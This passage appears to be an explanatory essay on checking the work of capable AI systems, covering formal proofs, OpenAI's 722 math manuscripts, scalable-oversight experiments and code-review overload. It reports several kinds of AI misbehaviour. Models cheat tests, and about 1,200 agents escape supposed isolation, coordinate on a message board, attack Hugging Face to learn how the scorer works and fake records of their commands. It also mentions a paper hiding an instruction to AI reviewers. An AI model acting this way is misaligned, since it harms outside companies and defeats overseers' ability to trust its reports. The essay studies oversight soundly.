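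Cheating is harder to fix, because training a model not to cheat may only teach it not to get caught. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. A clean test result could then mean either that the model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and evaluators couldn't tell which from the test alone.

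### One agent and twelve hundred

Most tests look at one copy of a model at a time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of many agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. Many of them had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents noticed traces of others in a shared system for installing software, and one used that system to set up a message board.

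Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined. Eventually about 1,200 took part and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents knew they would be scored, and their attempts to fool the scorer led them to attack a real company.

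There are several reasons why testing one agent would not have revealed this. The simplest is that a large group has more chances. Suppose each agent, working alone, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others. Someone who tests a single agent will almost certainly see nothing. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

If the agents stayed independent, a tester could allow for this with the same arithmetic as for rare failures. But an agent that finds a way can tell the rest, so a rare success can spread to hundreds of agents that would never have managed it themselves. Multiplying one agent's failure rate by 1,200 therefore gives the wrong answer.

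The agents also divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents split up and passed on. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. METR found that this cooperation let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone. A test that scores each agent separately would record a task failed to help the group as an ordinary failure.

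An agent tested alone also has no message board to join, so repeating the test will never show how the model responds to an invitation from 50 others. The model's parameters and training are the same whether it runs alone or in a group. Only the number of copies and the connections between them differ.

This is the best example so far of growth, here in the number of running copies, producing behaviour that smaller tests could not have predicted. It does not establish a threshold, because METR investigated only one incident and had no similar groups of 10 or 100 agents for comparison. In a random graph, a group can change abruptly once each member has more than one contact on average, which suggests looking for a similar change among agents. If it occurs, the number of connections could matter more than the number of agents, and 1,200 agents that cannot communicate would be no different from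 one agent tested 1,200 times.

Behavioural testing can still be used on groups if the agents are tested together, for example by running 1,000 connected agents in a closed environment and observing what they do. Keeping agents apart would also make single-agent tests more informative, but the developer would then have to test the barrier between them, and OpenAI had believed that these agents were isolated.

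Testers also need accurate records of what happened. Some agents worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found that they had done this successfully in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. There were about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

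## Can people check work they could not do themselves?

METR's investigators had more transcripts than they could read, and anyone who reviews a capable model's output may have the same problem. Reviewers may also be unable to do the work they are checking, though this matters only for some kinds of work.

In 2020 a team of researchers found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, RSA-250. The search, spread over many machines, would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A computer can check the answer in well under a millisecond by multiplying the two 125-digit factors. A schoolchild could do the same on paper with 15,625 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding. A wrong pair of factors fails this check whether it came from a guess, a team of mathematicians or a model with a trillion parameters.

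A formal proof has the same advantage, because a proof assistant can check it without any idea of how someone thought of it.

Sometimes only one of the two possible answers to a question is easy to check. Suppose someone wants to colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of their colours is enough to prove it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that it is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes, and only a computer could check it.

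Other work cannot quickly be shown to be right or wrong. A company can follow only one five-year strategy, so it never finds out how the others would have done. A long research project involves choosing which question to ask and which leads to drop, and a judge needs to know the field to see what the researchers missed. Forecasts can eventually be checked, but one outcome is little evidence of how good the forecaster is. It takes roughly 80 forecasts with known outcomes to distinguish someone whose "70 per cent" predictions come true 70 per cent of the time from someone whose come true 60 per cent of the time.

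### A proof too long to read

Kempe's flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map was short enough for Heawood to read and refute. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave a proof that nobody could check just by reading it. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of more than 1,400 arrangements of countries. They then used over 1,000 hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map.

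The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed the kind of knowledge involved. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, that is, to go through it and see for themselves that it worked. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so belief in the theorem depended partly on a computer experiment, as beliefs in physics depend on experiments.

Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs that people can follow, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them, and they start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" was a similar appeal to authority, although people had good reasons from engineering and physics to trust computers.

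Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people check a proof by surveying it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, a longer proof may need a different method of checking, but it is still the same kind of thing. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary calculation already relies on experience. A schoolchild who multiplies two 125-digit numbers trusts that the pencil marks haven't changed and that nobody's attention slipped.

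These replies seem right about proofs, since the computer's part differs from a page of hand calculation mainly in length. But Tymoczko had noticed a real loss, because someone who trusts a long calculation learns that the theorem is true but misses the explanation that following a short proof usually gives.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a version of the four-colour proof that a proof assistant could check completely, including the part Appel and Haken had left to their program. A sceptic now has to trust the proof assistant's small core, which has also checked thousands of unrelated proofs, instead of a program written for one theorem.

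People can also produce unreadable proofs without computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took up tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had fully understood it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the start-up Axiom Math used AI to formalise the proof in November 2026. The company says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

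### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says it is providing proofs in Lean for "many" of them.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) say that 42 per cent of the results have a complete Lean proof, which would be about 156 of the 372 problems. Quanta Magazine gives the share as about a third. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The figures may differ because people counted different things on different dates, but they all imply that no proof assistant has checked a large number of the results. In its notes to the collection, OpenAI warns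 that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

The first problem came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one of them also invalidated a construction used in the other two. None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). OpenAI also revised 14 others. It told reporters that its own audit had found the errors, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

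Errors spread easily here because the manuscripts depend on each other. For example, Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same collection, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is 86 per cent.

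By late November, mathematicians had found more errors that invalidated a paper's conclusions, and OpenAI had corrected them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Reading the proofs is going slowly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

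The poor writing makes this worse. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

The model solved about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An expert may need weeks to referee a difficult paper. Checking these written proofs is now harder than producing them, but checking the ones in Lean is still much easier than producing them.

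### Did the computer check the right theorem?

As with proofs about software, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's collection. The difficulty depends on the statement. The most celebrated result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a 199-page written proof, but an expert can check its formal statement without understanding the proof, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the function.

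The written proof is another matter. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. For every x ≥ −1,

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0,

because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 the wrong expression is −1, so the argument fails. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who was told only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

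They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean result uses a different argument and is weaker because it needs five. Hansen nevertheless thinks that the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the paper still needs a human referee.

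Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully. As with Turing's theorem about programs, this limit doesn't come from size, and their example is a two-line proof.

Experts disagreed over the statement of a later result. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they were satisfied, although they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

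Peter Woit of Columbia University disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, and argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. The two sides can accept every line of the Lean proof and still disagree about whether it solves the problem. They can debate this without reading 1,147 pages, because the dispute is only about what the theorem claims.

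### A weaker judge and a stronger system

Most work has no formal version, so a judge has to assess it directly. AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such oversight works when the judge is also an AI system.

They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer is Δ points weaker at the game, its chance of winning is

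P = 1/(1 + 10^(Δ/400)).

This gives 50 per cent for equal players, 36 per cent for a gap of 100 points, 24 per cent for 200, 9 per cent for 400 and 1 per cent for 800.

Engels and colleagues rated models' skill at a particular game separately from their general ability, because the two can differ. They found that models below some level of general ability are all equally hopeless at the game. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability until models play about as well as the game allows, and further ability no longer helps.

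They tested the approach on a version of Nim, a game in which players take turns removing counters, and then applied it to four other games. They also studied a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. The table gives their estimates of how often such oversight succeeds when the general gap is 400 points.

| Game | What it involves | Success rate |
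|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguing over the answer to a question | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finding hidden enemies among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Finding a security hole that the other side has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A simulated military conflict | 9.4% |

Success rates fall further as the systems get stronger. In these results, they also fall smoothly as the gap grows, with no sudden collapse. But the Elo formula is itself a smooth curve, and a study with a limited number of models could miss a sharp drop between two of them. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in these four games, and weaker evidence about anything else.

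The flat part at the top explains why some checks work however large the gap in ability. A child who plays noughts and crosses perfectly will never lose, even to a supercomputer, because the game leaves no room for greater skill. Multiplying two factors to check an answer also leaves no room for greater skill, but a more skilled checker can do better at finding a hidden fault in a million lines of code.

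A chain of overseers can help if overseers have some built-in advantage. Suppose it is worth 400 points at every step and the final system is 800 points above the first overseer. A single step across the whole gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps of 400 points each succeed 50 per cent of the time, so both succeed 25 per cent of the time. Four steps of 200 points raise the overall success rate to 33 per cent, but eight steps of 100 lower it to 27 per cent because there are more chances for one to fail. Even the best chain in this example fails two times in three.

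Debate did much better than the other games. In debate, one model defends an answer and another attacks it, so the judge doesn't have to find the flaw alone. If an argument has 1,000 steps, the attacking model can point to one bad step, and the judge needs to examine only that step.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. People who judged the debates chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people, some of whom had mistaken beliefs about COVID-19, to judge claims about it. Judges who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10 per cent more accurate than those who heard a single AI adviser.

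In both experiments, the researchers could score the judges because they knew the right answers. Khan and colleagues' debaters also had access to the story, an advantage they could share with the judge by quoting it. A model that understands a subject much better than its judge can't pass on that understanding in a quotation. It might also be able to build a false argument from so many plausible steps that even an honest critic can't find the bad one.

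### Reviewers with too much to read

Review can also fail because there is too much work to check, even when each piece is easy to judge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level.

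The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Before the change, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. If all these figures apply to the same period, there were 209 pull requests after the change for every 100 before it, and about 67 of those 209 had no human review, roughly six times as many as before.

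The company saw no obvious harm. It merged about the same proportion of changes as before, and the proportion of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is reassuring about faults that people notice quickly, but less informative about security holes, which may cause no harm for years until someone exploits them.

AI-written changes also got about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging, so the people who did review them seem to have taken some care. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up by letting work bypass human review, and its reviewers didn't get faster.

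*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of less thorough review in a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines on both human-written and AI-written code. AI-written changes were also less likely to be reviewed at all, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally. A few very productive contributors therefore seem to account for the gap.

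A company that hired twice as many programmers and no more reviewers would have the same shortage of reviewers, even without a large model. Replacing the reviewers with AI systems removes the shortage but adds new weaknesses, because people can write text to manipulate these systems. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph.

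Kirgis and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the judges had plenty of time and knew more than the producer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

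The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original researchers as judges because ordinary peer review is overstretched and its verdicts depend partly on luck. Someone who has spent months on a question knows which experiments matter and is hard to impress with a tidy report. But this method works only for questions that people have already answered, so it can't judge a model's work on questions that nobody has answered.

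### What a stronger producer can change

A check works even on answers from a system more capable than the checker if every wrong answer fails it and the system can't interfere with the checking. Multiplying a number's proposed factors to check them meets the first condition, and so does checking a proof with a bug-free proof assistant. The second condition can fail because agents sometimes attack the scorer instead of doing the task, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker on a separate machine makes interference much harder.

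Most human review lets some wrong answers through. Suppose a referee accepts every correct proof and 1 wrong proof in 100, and a model submits 4,000 proofs. If the model is right 9 per cent of the time, the referee accepts 360 correct proofs and about 36 wrong ones, so about 9 per cent of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, the referee accepts 4 correct proofs and about 40 wrong ones. A better model makes the same referee's verdicts more reliable, as long as its mistakes are no harder to spot.

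That last condition can fail as models become more capable. If developers train a model on the referee's approval, they reward every proof the referee accepts, whether right or wrong, and a more capable model may get better at producing both kinds. The referee's error rate could then rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 without the referee noticing.

| Output | How someone checks it | Effect of a more capable producer |
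|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | Multiply them | None |
| Formal proof | Run a proof assistant and read the statement | None on the proof, but the statement may be harder to read |
| Program with a clear specification | Prove it or test it | None on a proof, but tests may miss subtler faults |
| Written proof or research paper | Experts read it | Errors may be harder to find |
| Business strategy | Compare arguments, then wait | Bad advice may be more convincing |

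None of these checks uses the producer's parameter count. The last two rows depend on how far the producer's knowledge and skill exceed the judge's, and a small specialised model could exceed a judge in one subject while a much larger general model does not. People can narrow this gap by learning the subject, getting help from another model, or asking for the answer in a form that a machine can check.
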